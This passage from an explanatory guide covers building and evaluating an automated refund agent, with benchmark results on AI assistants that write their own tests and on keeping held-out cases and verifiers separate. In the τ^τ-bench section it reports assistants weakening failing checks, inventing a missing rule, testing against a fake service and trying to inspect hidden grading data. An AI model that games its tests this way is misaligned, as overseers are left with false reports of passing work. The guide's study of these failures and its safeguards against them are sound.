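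Gains also depend on how closely the new cases resemble the old ones. In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li and colleagues ran a short search on three tasks about speeding up computer systems. On a scale from 0 to 1, scores rose by 0.12 on those tasks, by 0.06 on others of the same type, and by 0.03 when a different model used the new harness. They showed no clear gain on unrelated work. This is fairly encouraging for a refund agent, because its future requests should resemble its test cases.

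The ban on case-specific edits is the best-supported explanation for HarnessCompass's lead over AHE, because it produced most of the held-out gain before the researchers added anything else. No study has compared all these explanations under the same conditions.

### When the builder writes its own tests

A coding assistant can build the whole agent and write the tests for it. *τ^τ-bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) measures how well this works on 53 tasks. In each task, an assistant receives a company's handbooks, emails, support transcripts and other records, and has to build a customer-service agent. In some tasks, it can also question a simulated client who knows requirements that the records omit. The assistant never sees the final tests, so it has to write its own.

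The best assistant, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, built agents that passed 23.9% of the hidden simulations. Agents built by an expert with a model passed 82.2%, but the expert knew the rules that the assistants had to find. The average also depends heavily on banking, which has 35 of the 53 tasks and 2,969 separate facts to recover. Claude Opus 5's agents passed 5.9% of the banking simulations. In retail, the closest match to the refund shop, they passed 72.8%, and the expert's agents passed 84.0%.

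In a retail build that Shi and colleagues describe in detail, GPT-5.6-sol, working in Codex, wrote ten test conversations and built an agent that passed all of them. That agent passed 59.7% of the hidden simulations, while the expert's best agent passed 85.8%. Most of the simulations that GPT-5.6-sol's agent failed involved parts of the policy that the ten test conversations didn't cover.

One test failed because the company's software returned a field called `orderStatus` where the documentation listed `status`, which led the assistant to correct its code. A test can expose a fault like this because the software behaves differently from what the builder expected, but it can't expose a rule the builder never found. The client in this task knew 19 facts that weren't in the records, and the assistant found two of them before submitting the agent.

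Some assistants changed the tests to suit the agent. In six runs, all with Kimi K3 in Kimi Code, the assistant weakened its own failing checks instead of correcting the agent. In one run, an assistant couldn't find a document that the records mentioned, so it invented the missing rule, wrote a test for it and adjusted the agent until the test passed. Another built a fake version of a failing service, tested the agent against that, and submitted the agent although the real test still failed. This resembles the VerifierBench cases in which an assistant's examples shared its verifier's mistaken assumption.

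On tasks with a client, agents averaged 0.16 when the assistant building them asked no questions and 0.50 when it asked at least four. Better assistants may also ask more questions, so the questions may not have caused the whole difference. But one assistant searched three times for a memo, gave up and submitted the agent without asking the client, who could have supplied the missing figure of $2,500.

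### Rules for the refund agent

The person or assistant that builds the agent shouldn't decide what counts as correct. For the shop, the manager can decide the expected outcome of each case, and one assistant can turn these decisions into checks while another works on the agent. Both assistants should have the full policy, be able to ask the manager questions, and get the same answers. If they both work from the same mistaken summary of the policy, using separate sessions is not enough.

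The builder also shouldn't be able to open the verifier or the held-out cases. In τ^τ-bench, between 17% and 42% of runs, depending on the assistant and its harness, included an attempt to find hidden test data or inspect the grading. None succeeded, because the researchers had kept that material out of the environment. The shop can store its verifier and held-out cases on a machine the builder can't reach and send the builder only the results.

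Measuring an improvement usually takes more cases than searching for one. If the shop has 200 cases, it could give the program 50, use 20 to choose among the finalists and hold out 130. Those 130 are fewer than the 155 needed in the earlier example to detect a 10-point improvement. Paraphrases of the same request belong in the same group, or the held-out cases will be too similar to those used in the search.

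Each group should still cover every kind of request. In a later stage of Xu's experiment, one edit made a whole category of tasks impossible. The system had rerun 20 older tasks to catch such damage, but none belonged to that category.

The program should confirm that an edit helps before keeping it. An edit with no effect still has almost a 50% chance of scoring higher than the current version on one run. Requiring a second win on fresh trials reduces this to about 25%, and a third to about 12.5%. The developer can also search new prompts for order numbers, product names and phrases from the test cases, and should always reject an instruction such as "If the customer mentions headphones, refund order 1001."

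Held-out cases lose some of their value each time someone uses them to make a decision, so the developer should decide in advance when to check the results, for example once before each release, and record every check. If a version fails and the developer reads the transcripts to fix it, those cases belong in the search set from then on. Recent support tickets can replace them in the held-out set.

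During a search, the evaluator stays fixed. If someone discovers a false acceptance, the developer should stop the search, because every further round may reward the same mistake. The revision should follow VeriEvolve's procedure, with one new attempt that must fail and a similar one that must pass. The developer then regrades the stored trials and restarts from a variant that still does well. An entry in the log could look like this:

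```
Evaluator version 4, 3 December 2026
Problem: accepted a refusal of a $100.01 refund without a ticket
Found in: trial 212, variant 31
Rule: 3, pass any refund above $100 to a person
Change: the over-limit case now requires one new ticket
New attempts: refusal without a ticket (fail), refusal with a ticket (pass)
Stored trials with a new verdict: 46, all from variants 24 to 31
Approved by: the manager, who hadn't seen the new scores
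Search restarted from: variant 23
```

The list of changed verdicts shows when the search began to benefit from the error. Variants 24 to 31 may also contain useful edits, so the developer can keep the variants and retest those edits under version 4.
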